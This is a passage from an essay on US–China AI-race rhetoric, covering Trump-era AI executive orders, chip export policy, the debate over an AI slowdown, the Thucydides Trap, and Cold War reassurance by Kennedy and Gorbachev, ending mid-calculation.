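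To apply Biggs's test, suppose Trump had stopped believing in a race with China and everything else had stayed the same. He would still have had the order's other reasons: fifty sets of rules are expensive for start-ups, some state laws might make models give ideologically biased answers, and others regulate business beyond the state's borders. The companies would still have wanted fewer rules. The policy would probably have survived, so belief in the race was at most one cause of it.

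The race argument also hasn't persuaded Congress. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a Republican and a Democrat in the House had drafted a much shorter ban. Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) reported that, within a week, the White House was offering to support laws on online safety, digital copies of real people and age checks in return for overriding the states. The size of that offer suggests that mentioning China was not enough to win the argument. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more, six months after Trump had warned them not to. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described a privacy group that had contested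 every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order.

### The order Trump postponed for twelve days

Trump's clearest use of the AI race to justify a decision came on 21 May 2026, when he called off that afternoon's signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity with a few hours' notice. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he also said the order "could have been a blocker".

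The modest order would have told agencies to use AI to improve the defences of government networks and set up a voluntary scheme for officials to see new models before release. In Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), people familiar with the plans gave a more mundane reason for the delay, that several chief executives couldn't come. A day later Fortune attributed the decision to lobbying by technology billionaires, while noting that much of Trump's movement favoured regulating AI.

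On 2 June Trump signed an order that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls "nearly identical" to the version shelved earlier. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, says its main purpose is to let the government check top models for national security risks. One notable change, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), is that the signed version encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

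The shorter period could be a concession to the argument about China or to companies that disliked waiting three months, or officials may have made the change before 21 May. The episode does show that Trump could tell the public a policy endangered America's lead and then sign most of it twelve days later. Audience costs should have made that difficult, but there is no sign that he faced any.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

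In September 2026 Trump refused a much larger request. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day Trump said America was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but also warned against losing America's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for action to slow development.

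Abiri calls the reasoning behind answers like Trump's the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. He thinks it depends on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules seriously slow developers down, and that going faster without safeguards makes a country safer overall. To dispute the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

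Someone who expects AI to become decisive very soon could answer that even a lead of a few months is worth having, and that a shrinking lead is a reason to hurry. Abiri's evidence on how rules affect innovation is also limited because, as he acknowledges, much of the research is about environmental law. But he argues persuasively that politicians usually assert these claims without defending them. He also thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike accountability and politicians who like simple stories, which would mean that they are using race talk rather than being constrained by it.

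Trump had reasons besides competition with China to refuse a slowdown. On 14 September he called the warnings about AI "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). If he doesn't believe AI is dangerous, he doesn't need China as a reason to ignore the warnings. He also sees AI as a boost to the economy, and Garekar describes his preference for light regulation as clear since January 2025.

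David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of the administration's AI policy, barely used the race argument in the replies that Garekar and the Associated Press quote. He accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and said that companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the idea that America is in a race it must not lose, because a voluntary slowdown by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would give China as much time to catch up as a compulsory one.

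The administration had already banned two leading American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks in June 2026 because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity protections. Officials used export control law because they had no AI safety law to rely on. The administration's promise to win the AI race did not stop it from interrupting a leading American developer when it saw a specific danger.

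The AI companies may have been bound by their own race talk. OpenAI had spent years telling Washington that America must beat China, and Amodei had warned in 2024 of what would happen if China built powerful AI first. When Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive supported a slowdown, President Trump answered with much the same argument. This resembles Snyder's blowback, in which those who spread a story later find that others hold them to it. The resemblance is imperfect, because Trump's view of China as a rival didn't depend on OpenAI, and Amodei's proposal still included keeping a lead.

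### Selling chips to China in order to win

Chip policy is the best evidence that race talk did not bind the administration. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it allowed them again. Days later, America's AI Action Plan called denying computing power to foreign adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security".

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the change to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told Trump that it was better to have China depend on American chips than do without them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same case with his remark about addiction. Sacks put the argument in more general terms, and Transformer quotes him as saying that winning the race means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

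Sacks and Huang used the escape that Krebs and Jackson describe, accepting that America had to win but denying that withholding chips was the way to do it. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term tried to hold the administration to the older meaning of winning. In a letter to Lutnick, they called the chip sales "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge. They argued from the administration's own standard, as the theory requires, but failed because the administration already had an answer.

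The redefinition also happened quickly, with the same slogan coming to support a nearly opposite policy. Phenomenal World notes that in March 2025, when the White House sought advice for the action plan, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware. By September, the head of AMD, an Nvidia competitor, told a Washington summit that the most advanced chips should stay under control but that the industry had an opportunity to spread American technology abroad.

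This was easier because several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If the race ends when someone builds AGI, every chip sold to China brings a Chinese victory closer, but without that endpoint, winning looks more like market share, and chip sales count towards it.

Money probably mattered too. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. But in November 2026 the administration restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres. It used talk of a race to defend both decisions, so that talk can't explain why it allowed sales in 2025 and restricted access in 2026.

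Race talk seems to limit the reasons American leaders give more than the policies they choose, but Chinese leaders hear those reasons too. Some reportedly found Lutnick's defence of the H20 sales insulting, and China's foreign ministry criticised Amodei's proposal to slow down while democracies kept their lead. If American leaders have to present every friendly step as a move in the race before Americans will accept it, China learns very little from those steps. Race talk could therefore do damage even if it never changed an American decision.

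### Whether voters would punish a slowdown

Audience costs depend on what the audience wants, and most Americans don't seem to want AI to develop quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In the worked model, if voters rewarded restraint by 0.5 instead of punishing it by 0.5, the trust a leader needed would fall to 50%.

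The poll doesn't settle the matter, because people can think AI is moving too fast and still refuse to let China get ahead. An older experiment suggests that many do hold both views. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told everyone that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article with one of three messages:

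- America should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race carried the same risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether America should invest more in military AI even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, so most people apparently didn't see the two policies as alternatives.

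The call to stay ahead made little difference to what people wanted. Only the warning of war that quoted Musk had a clear effect, which was to reduce support for military investment. This is mildly encouraging for critics of race talk, since it suggests that describing the dangers of a race can move opinion more than urging people to win it. But even the group that read no article had heard that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show what people would have thought if nobody had mentioned one. It also took place four years before ChatGPT, when few Americans had used anything like today's AI.

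A better test would copy Tomz's design. Half the respondents would read about a president who promised to win the AI race and later agreed to slow down, and half about one who slowed down without having made the promise. Given the current polls, the penalty for breaking the promise might be small, especially if the president explained what had changed. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that voters are much more forgiving of a president who backs down from a threat because of new information.

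Politicians may worry more about donors than about voters. Leading the Future, a political fund started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour its AI agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A member of Congress who votes to slow AI down might please most voters and still face a well-funded campaign claiming that the vote helped China.

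## The Thucydides Trap as a frame for US–China technology rivalry

The Thucydides Trap is the theory that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, named it after the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. He casts China as Athens and the United States as Sparta. The theory is about war in general, but writers now also apply it to AI. Its critics argue that repeating the prediction could help it come true, and others make the same complaint about the AI race narrative.

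### Allison's argument

Allison first used the phrase in a 2012 essay for the Financial Times, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Reading a Rising China Through the Wrong Ancient Script* (2026). He developed the idea in a 2015 essay for the Atlantic and in his 2017 book *Destined for War*. He starts from a sentence by Thucydides, quoting a translation in which "the rise of Athens and the fear that this instilled in Sparta" made war inevitable.

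In Allison's account, a rising state becomes more confident and wants more respect and influence, while the ruling state grows fearful and defends its position. Under this strain, a crisis the two could normally manage, such as the 1914 assassination of an Austrian archduke, can pull them into a war neither wanted. This is close to the spiral model, except that the fear starts with a shift in power.

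In the 2015 essay, Allison wrote that the defining question about global order for this generation was whether China and the United States could escape the trap. His team had found 16 such rivalries over 500 years, 12 of which ended in war. He didn't claim that war was certain, and he argued that both sides had avoided it in the other four cases by making large and painful adjustments.

### How Allison's team counted

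According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team looked for every case since 1500 in which a ruling power faced a fast-growing rival that could displace it. The rivalry could be over a region, such as continental Europe, or a domain, such as the seas. The researchers relied on standard histories and used the *New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements between historians. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year.

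The Belfer Center acknowledged that nobody has an agreed measure of national power, so its list of rivalries depends on historians' opinions about which states were rising. The oldest case, between Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, shows how much judgement the list requires. The Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* labels it "no war" because the two settled their overseas claims in the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. But the same entry mentions that Portugal had fought Castile and Aragon, which later formed Spain, for five years in the 1470s.

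Allison's team could answer that the 1470s war was about who should inherit the Castilian throne, and that Spain didn't threaten Portugal's position until the 1490s. That defence is reasonable, but the team counted the wars between France and the Habsburgs as a case of the trap, and those were also partly about inherited claims. A stricter reader might drop Portugal and Spain because their treaty came six years before the project's starting date of 1500.

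| Way of counting | Wars | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's count | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Count the 1470s war | 13 | 16 | 81% |
| Drop Portugal and Spain | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| Only rivalries since 1945 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Either change to the Portuguese case makes the record look more violent, so neither helps Allison's critics. The last row helps them more. It contains the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990, and nuclear weapons have made war between great powers far more destructive than it was for the Habsburgs. But two cases can't establish much, and neither can sixteen. Even if all sixteen were reliable and independent, twelve wars would be compatible with an underlying rate of war anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

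The biggest gap in the count is that it doesn't show how often great powers fought when no rival was catching up. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether power shifts make war more likely. European great powers fought often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so some of the wars in the count might have happened anyway. The team also reports that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria, so most modern wars have had other causes.

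Allison replies that he never meant to do statistics. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania notes that the book's appendix "Seven Straw Men" addresses the objection that the data set is too small, and he takes this as an admission that the work might not survive statistical scrutiny. Allison's reply would be fine if readers remembered the appendix, but they remember that twelve of the sixteen cases ended in war. Henry Kissinger, for example, hopes in his endorsement, in the Belfer Center's *Press Reviews and Praise*, that America and China will be the fifth case to end peacefully rather than the thirteenth to end in war.

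### What Thucydides wrote

Some scholars think Allison also misreads his main source. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), a scathing review of his book, criticizes it for not even listing Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian, two leading historians of ancient Greece, in its index. Kagan had argued that Athenian power was not growing in the years just before the war, and that leaders on both sides could have avoided it.

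The translation matters too, as it did with China's 2017 AI plan, because Thucydides' verb is closer to "compelled" than to "made inevitable". He also describes a debate in which the Spartan king Archidamus urged delay before the assembly voted for war, which suggests that the Spartans had a choice. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner thinks Thucydides' main lesson is about the hubris of powerful states, since Athens ruined itself with an ambitious expedition to Sicily.

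*Counterarguments* sets out the usual defence, that Thucydides meant "inevitable" as an exaggeration. If so, Allison and the classicists disagree less than the tone of the reviews suggests. But the title *Destined for War* is bound to lead some readers to think that war is literally inevitable.

The most thorough critique of Allison's argument is *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), by the political scientist Steve Chan. Six scholars reviewed the book in an *H-Diplo* roundtable introduced by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020). Chan objects that Allison pays too little attention to leaders' choices and to chance. He also rejects the assumption that rising states want to overturn the existing order while ruling states want to preserve it. He finds the evidence about China's aims inconclusive and thinks the United States under Trump was more disruptive than China.

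Chan recommends that the United States accommodate China, including by reducing its support for Taiwan. Ja Ian Chong, one of the reviewers, questions whether accommodation would be enough. This is the same disagreement as the one between the spiral and deterrence models, and counting past wars can't settle it.

### From Athens to AI

Allison applied his ideas about great-power rivalry to AI in *The Clash of AI Superpowers* (2020), an article for the National Interest. In a version on the magazine's website, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, he calls AlphaGo's victory China's "Sputnik moment". Following the investor Kai-Fu Lee, he writes that Xi Jinping reacted personally to the Go champion's defeat, set targets for 2020 and 2025 that put China on a path to dominance by 2030, and chose five companies as national champions.

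The real origins of the 2017 plan were much more complicated than Allison's version, in which one leader sees a rival's success and commits his country to overtaking it. Rising powers behave this way in the theory, so the frame may have made his version more convincing than it should have been.

In August 2020 Allison returned to the subject with Eric Schmidt, who then chaired the national commission on AI. In *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (Allison and Schmidt, 2020), they wrote that they wanted to "sound an alarm" over China's progress and that the United States "can and must win" this race. They also worried about the dangers of an unconstrained AI arms race.

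Three years earlier, in The Diplomat (2017), Allison had used almost the same words to say that his book was meant to "sound the alarm" about the danger of war. If fear in the ruling power is half of what causes these wars, telling Americans that China is about to overtake them adds to that danger. Allison could reply that the warning about China was true, and that a country that falls behind isn't any safer. But his advice is consistent only if America can win the AI race without frightening China into doing something desperate.

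AI is also an awkward case for the theory because it's unclear whether China is catching up. China looks like a rising power judging by its best models, but not by its spending on AI infrastructure.

The phrase "Thucydides Trap" has spread despite this. *The 'China Threat'* examines how American scholars used it alongside "new Cold War", and how the idea of a Chinese threat then entered the Trump administration's rhetoric. By September 2026, the phrase was a standard way to discuss AI. *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (Wang, 2026) discusses it in connection with the AI rivalry and the call for a slowdown.

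### How belief in the trap could cause a war

In *Traps and Avoidable Wars*, published in The American Conservative, Michael Vlahos argues that Allison's warning gives a war with China "an aura of inevitability" and so makes it more likely. Chan has a similar worry about academic theories of rising powers. If analysts keep telling leaders that periods when a power is rising are dangerous, leaders may treat them as dangerous.

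*The Iron Dice* (Tierney, 2024), a study of fatalism among national leaders, gives the best account of how expecting war might make it more likely. Leaders who think war is certain stop looking for ways to avoid it. If they also think their military advantage is temporary, they have a reason to fight now.

Tierney's clearest example is Japan in 1941. Its naval chief of staff argued that Japan had a chance of winning then but would only grow weaker. When a report found that Japan's war production was a tenth of America's, the army ordered every copy destroyed. On 6 December, Japanese diplomats in Washington cabled that a deal might still be possible, and Tokyo ignored them.

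Allison's cases include an older example from the 1620s, when the Habsburg general Wallenstein planned a Baltic fleet that he regarded as purely defensive. The Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, saw it as a threat, came to think war was inevitable, and argued for striking first. He invaded Germany in 1630.

These cases show that fatalism can be dangerous, but they don't show that it caused the wars by itself. An American embargo was draining Japan's fuel, so its leaders had good reason to think that waiting would weaken them. Tierney also argues that leaders often become fatalistic because they already face a disaster and don't want to feel responsible for it. Fatalism can therefore be a result of an approaching war as well as a cause. Neither the Japanese navy nor Gustavus Adolphus got the idea that war was inevitable from an academic theory.

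In AI, a temporary advantage would be a lead in chips or models. A government that expected to lose its lead within two years, and expected a conflict with its rival anyway, would be more tempted to sabotage the rival's laboratories while it still could. Tierney thinks the risk of war with China might rise if Chinese officials decided that war was inevitable, and he advises American leaders to avoid provocations that would confirm that belief.

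So far the phrase doesn't seem to have made many Americans fatalistic. In a CSIS survey, 11% of the public thought a major conflict with China was inevitable and another 26% thought it likely. Among "thought leaders", the figures were 1% and 15%. These people have presumably heard about the Thucydides Trap more often than anyone, yet they were the least convinced. (Perhaps they had also read the critics.)

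### Experiments with television clips

*Are the US and China fated to fight?* (Gries and Jing, 2019) reports the most direct test of such stories. It describes two online experiments, with about 258 Americans in the first and 129 in the second. Participants watched real CNN interviews that described China's rise either as good for both countries or as a contest in which one side's gain was the other's loss. In the second experiment, the friendly clip featured former Treasury secretary Hank Paulson, and the hostile clip featured former Goldman Sachs partner Peter Kiernan.

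Viewers of the hostile clip were angrier about China's rise, scoring 3.44 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.32 for the others. In Gries and Jing's analysis, the clip explained about 7% of the variation in anger, a medium-sized effect. More nationalistic viewers reacted more strongly.

Gries and Jing conclude that the hostile story made people see more competition, which increased their mistrust and anger, and that these feelings made them want a tougher China policy. The evidence that the story increased mistrust is weak. In the second experiment, average trust in the Chinese people and government was slightly lower after the hostile clip, but the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that, because they varied only the clips, some unmeasured factor could have caused both the feelings and the policy views. In the worked model, hostile talk does harm by lowering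 trust, but this experiment gives better evidence that it raises anger.

A companion paper, *War or Peace?* (2017), seems to use the same participants as the second experiment and adds a game with real money. Two players had 30 seconds during which either could click a red button. If neither clicked, each got a $3 bonus. Otherwise, the first to click got $2.50 and the other got 50 cents.

The game is a trust dilemma. Suppose that if both players want to click, each is equally likely to be first. Holding back then has the higher average payoff only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to hold back, which happens to be the same threshold as in the worked model. Viewers expected 51% of Chinese players to strike after the friendly clip and 59% after the hostile one, so average trust, meaning the share they expected to hold back, was 49% and 41%. Trust was lower after the hostile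 clip, but the average was below two-thirds in both groups.

After the hostile clip, participants struck at Chinese players 13 percentage points more often than at Japanese players. After the friendly clip, the gap was 3 points, which could be due to chance. This looks like an effect of the story, but the evidence fell just short of the usual standard (p = 0.067), and the two groups had already behaved differently in a practice round.

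The game also gives some support to the spiral model. When participants imagined a version in which only they could strike, most said they probably wouldn't, so they seem to have attacked mainly out of fear. In a separate experiment with 106 Chinese students, those who thought a military conflict with America or Japan was more likely were also more likely to strike at players from those countries. But the researchers only measured that expectation and did not manipulate it, so it may not have been the cause.

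Judging by the papers' descriptions, the clips did not cover the Thucydides Trap itself. Every group in the second experiment watched a clip, so the hostile interview may have made people angrier, or the friendly one may have calmed them down. The participants were also members of the public deciding alone, minutes after watching television, while governments have advisers and more time.

Later experiments study expectations about power and growth rather than stories. Schweinberger (2022) and Nguyen report parallel surveys in China and the United States, which support the idea that people in a declining power are less keen on trade cooperation than people in a rising one. In a laboratory game by Villeval and her co-authors, players could leave a rival alone or challenge it, and they fought most when the economic outlook was getting worse. Jiang (2025), in *War and Peace*, preregistered an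 accompanying survey that asked Americans to predict the chance of a US–China conflict under good and bad growth scenarios.

These findings suggest another way the trap could become self-fulfilling. If Americans come to believe their country is in decline, they may support less cooperation and more confrontation, even if nobody persuades them that China is hostile. The laboratory game is only indirect evidence for this because its players faced real changes in how much money they could make.

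### How Xi Jinping uses the phrase

Xi has talked about the trap for more than a decade. In a speech in Seattle in September 2015, he said no such thing existed, but that if major countries kept making strategic miscalculations, "they might create such traps for themselves". This is close to the self-fulfilling argument, although he blamed miscalculation rather than the theory. Barack Obama, who discussed the trap with him at their summit that month, said the two countries could manage their disagreements.

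In October 2023, Xi told a group of US senators led by Chuck Schumer that the trap was not inevitable, and he said so again to Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024. When he met Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, he asked how Trump planned to avoid the trap, according to a Guardian report quoted in *Xi Jinping Lays Out the New Rules for Trump* (Corky, 2026). At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome."

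In his own opening remarks that day, Trump talked about how the two countries had fought together in the Second World War (Garekar, 2026, *Trump, Xi urge pursuit of common ground as they meet*). Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, took Xi's remark to mean that China was rising and America declining, and found it strange that a president would let it pass.

Other Americans are more suspicious. *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap* (Smith and Zhang, 2026) argues that Beijing uses the phrase to put the responsibility for keeping the peace on the established power. Yu calls the theory "fatalistic pseudo-history" and thinks it encourages the Chinese Communist Party's belief that it is destined to replace America.

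Smith and Zhang have a point, because asking an American president how he will avoid the trap implies that avoiding it is his job. Xi also used to deny that the trap exists and now cites it as a reason to cooperate, which makes sense if he has found it useful. But China would want America to accommodate it whether it sought security or expansion, so Xi's use of the phrase is weak evidence of which it seeks.

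Xi's public statements count against the strongest version of the self-fulfilling claim, that Allison's theory has convinced Beijing it must fight. Tierney's danger sign is a leader who believes that war is coming whatever he does, and Xi has spent eleven years telling Americans that war is not inevitable. He could be more fatalistic in private.

### Telling a warning from a prophecy

Allison thinks silence would be more dangerous than his warning. In The Diplomat, he compared today's complacency to the years before 1914, when Norman Angell's bestseller *The Great Illusion* persuaded millions of readers that trade had made war irrational. If leaders heed Allison's warning and avoid war, the warning will have helped make his prediction wrong.

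Biden wrote in his endorsement of Allison's book that he had regularly sought Allison's advice as a senator and as vice president. Yet as president he approved the 2022 chip controls, which were bound to alarm Beijing. A president can evidently know about the trap and still not know which policies will avoid it.

The outcome won't settle the argument either. If there is no war, Allison can say that people heeded him, and his critics can say there was never a trap. If there is a war, he can say he was right, and they can say he helped cause it.

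Better evidence would measure how likely people think war is separately from whether they think leaders can prevent it. The Thucydides Trap should make people think war is more likely whether it works as a useful warning or a harmful prophecy. But people who take it as a warning should still believe that leaders can prevent war and become keener on talks and limits on military AI, while people who take it as a prophecy should lose that belief and become keener on acting first.

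An experiment with three groups could test whether the Thucydides Trap makes people fatalistic about the US–China AI rivalry. The first group would read about the rivalry with no mention of the trap. The second would also read that 12 of 16 past rivalries between a rising and a ruling power ended in war. The third would read all of this and an account of how the other four stayed peaceful. If the figure alone made people fatalistic but the peaceful cases reversed the effect, the problem would be how people present the theory rather than the theory itself.

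Government records would be harder to get but more convincing. They could show whether officials mentioned the trap before a decision or only afterwards, and whether they used it to argue for restraint or for speed. No public evidence yet shows that the phrase changed a decision about AI in Washington or Beijing. Until such records are released, researchers could try the experiment in war games, where officials already rehearse the crises in which fatalism would matter most.

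## How Kennedy and Gorbachev reassured a rival, and what could be copied for AI

If talk of a race can lower a rival's trust, a government might also be able to raise it. Reassurance means acting to persuade a rival that your state is a security seeker, which wants to be safe rather than to expand. This is hard because an expansionist state has good reason to pretend to be a security seeker too. During the Cold War, John F. Kennedy in 1963 and Mikhail Gorbachev from 1985 both tried reassurance with some success.

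### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

By the summer of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had failed for years to agree on a nuclear test ban, mainly because they disagreed about inspections. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both governments. On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and the Cold War, according to the U.S. State Department's *328. Editorial Note*. He praised the Soviet people's achievements and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he and his speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, had hidden the text from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment in case officials tried to stop the speech.

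*Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Matthew Bunn, 2023) and *JFK's American University Speech Echoes Through Time* (Daryl Kimball) describe a quick exchange of steps. A 1987 article in the Clinton St. Quarterly reports the halt to bomber production.

| 1963 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **10 June and the days after** | Speech and conditional halt to atmospheric tests | Lets citizens hear the speech on American radio and prints it in full |
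| **15 June** | — | Orders a halt to production of strategic bombers |
| **By 20 June** | Agrees to a hotline | Agrees to a hotline |
| **July** | Sends negotiators to Moscow | Accepts for the first time a ban on atmospheric tests alone |
| **25 July** | Concludes the Limited Test Ban Treaty | Concludes the Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| **Following months** | Trims military spending, bomb material and troops in Central Europe; sells grain to the Soviets | Trims the same three things |

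The treaty left underground tests legal. The two governments had avoided their dispute over inspections by choosing a limit that each could check without inspectors. The cuts that followed had no verification, though officials consulted informally before announcing them.

The speech probably gets more credit for the treaty than it deserves. Kennedy used it to announce that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, so both sides had presumably agreed to them already. He and Khrushchev had also written to each other about arms control, including a test ban, as the missile crisis ended. But within weeks of the speech, Khrushchev dropped his demand that a treaty ban all tests. Kimball thinks the speech profoundly affected Khrushchev, though a more cautious reading is that it hastened an agreement both leaders wanted.

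The exchange closely resembled a plan that the psychologist Charles Osgood had published the year before in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a policy of reducing tension and takes a step large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites a response without demanding a particular one. If the rival responds, the next step is bigger, and the exchange becomes what Osgood called an arms race in reverse. If not, the first side keeps taking small steps long enough that the rival can't dismiss them as a trick. It answers hostile acts firmly without giving up the policy.

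It is unclear whether Kennedy was following this plan. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* says he knew Osgood's book. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist on nuclear arms control, found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, but that doesn't prove he read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

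The sociologist Amitai Etzioni traced these steps in "The Kennedy Experiment" and tried to explain why they had stalled by the autumn. In passages quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly, he argues that the Soviets responded too well, with offers of their own that Washington had to match to avoid spoiling the mood. West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. The Belfer Center article points out that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Johnson, so the experiment slowed more than it ended.

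### How Gorbachev changed some American minds

Gorbachev started with gestures similar to Kennedy's but got much less in return. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, which the United States also rejected.

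Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries, classes Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 as requiring too little sacrifice to be informative. A government that meant to deceive could have made the same proposals, since it could resume testing at any time and a promise about the year 2000 would commit it to very little.

Gorbachev's later moves were harder to fake. According to *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016), he believed that the superpowers were caught in a spiral and that Soviet forces in Europe, which were organised for attack, gave the West good reason to be afraid. In 1986 he agreed to let foreign inspectors check military activity on Soviet soil. The head of the general staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason" for supporting the inspections.

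In 1987 Gorbachev made three concessions on intermediate-range missiles. He stopped requiring limits on Reagan's planned missile shield as a condition of a deal, accepted inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and offered to remove the missiles from Asia as well as Europe. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It eliminated all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in total, according to Brookings (2016).

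The United States did not match these concessions, but it didn't exploit them either. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser at the time, later described three principles the administration followed: it would not try to undermine the Soviet system, let other disputes stop the arms talks, or boast publicly when Moscow gave way. Wheeler and colleagues argue that this was enough to convince Gorbachev that further concessions would be safe. Howard Lutnick's remark about addiction was the opposite of this restraint.

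Senior American officials drew different conclusions from the same Soviet actions. Yarhi-Milo finds that until mid-1987, Reagan thought the Soviet Union was expansionist. The missile concessions made him and his secretary of state, George Shultz, reconsider. In 1988, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections and an independent judiciary persuaded them that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist.

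Reagan also gave great weight to things that required little of Moscow. He liked Gorbachev, whom he met at four summits. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some of those people received exit permits.

Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until late 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty nor the retreat from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. The intelligence agencies mostly judged Soviet intentions by counting weapons, and the Soviet Union still had many after the treaty.

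In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops, whatever the West did. A CIA official told senators that anyone who had predicted this a week earlier would have been called crazy. Andrew Bowen's *Getting Your Message Across* (2021), a study of nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, argues that Americans believed the offer was genuine because Gorbachev was taking on his own military. In Bowen's theory, a gesture convinces foreigners when it puts the leader's job at risk.

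But President-elect George H. W. Bush and his adviser Brent Scowcroft did not change their view of Soviet intentions. They thought hardliners might overthrow Gorbachev and reverse everything, so the political risk that made the gesture convincing also made it look unlikely to last. According to Bowen, Bush began to change his mind only when he met Gorbachev in Malta a year later.

A bigger cut had achieved even less in 1960, when Khrushchev announced that he would remove 1.2 million troops. The Eisenhower administration believed him and correctly guessed that he was defying his generals. But it also saw that he could spare the troops because he was relying on nuclear missiles, which by then worried Americans more. A government that cut its drone programmes while spending heavily on AGI would likewise do little to reassure its rivals.

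### Why a safe gesture is often a weak one

A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of a state's intentions because an expansionist state would be less willing to perform it than a security seeker would. In the worked model, B's confidence that A was a security seeker fell from 75% to 60% when A's leaders talked of winning, below the two-thirds that restraint requires. Suppose A then makes a gesture that 60% of security seekers would make but only 20% of expansionist states would.

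Of the 225 states that talked of winning, 135 were security seekers and 90 were expansionist. The gesture would come from 81 of the security seekers and 18 of the others, so 81 of the 99 states that make it, or about 82%, are security seekers:

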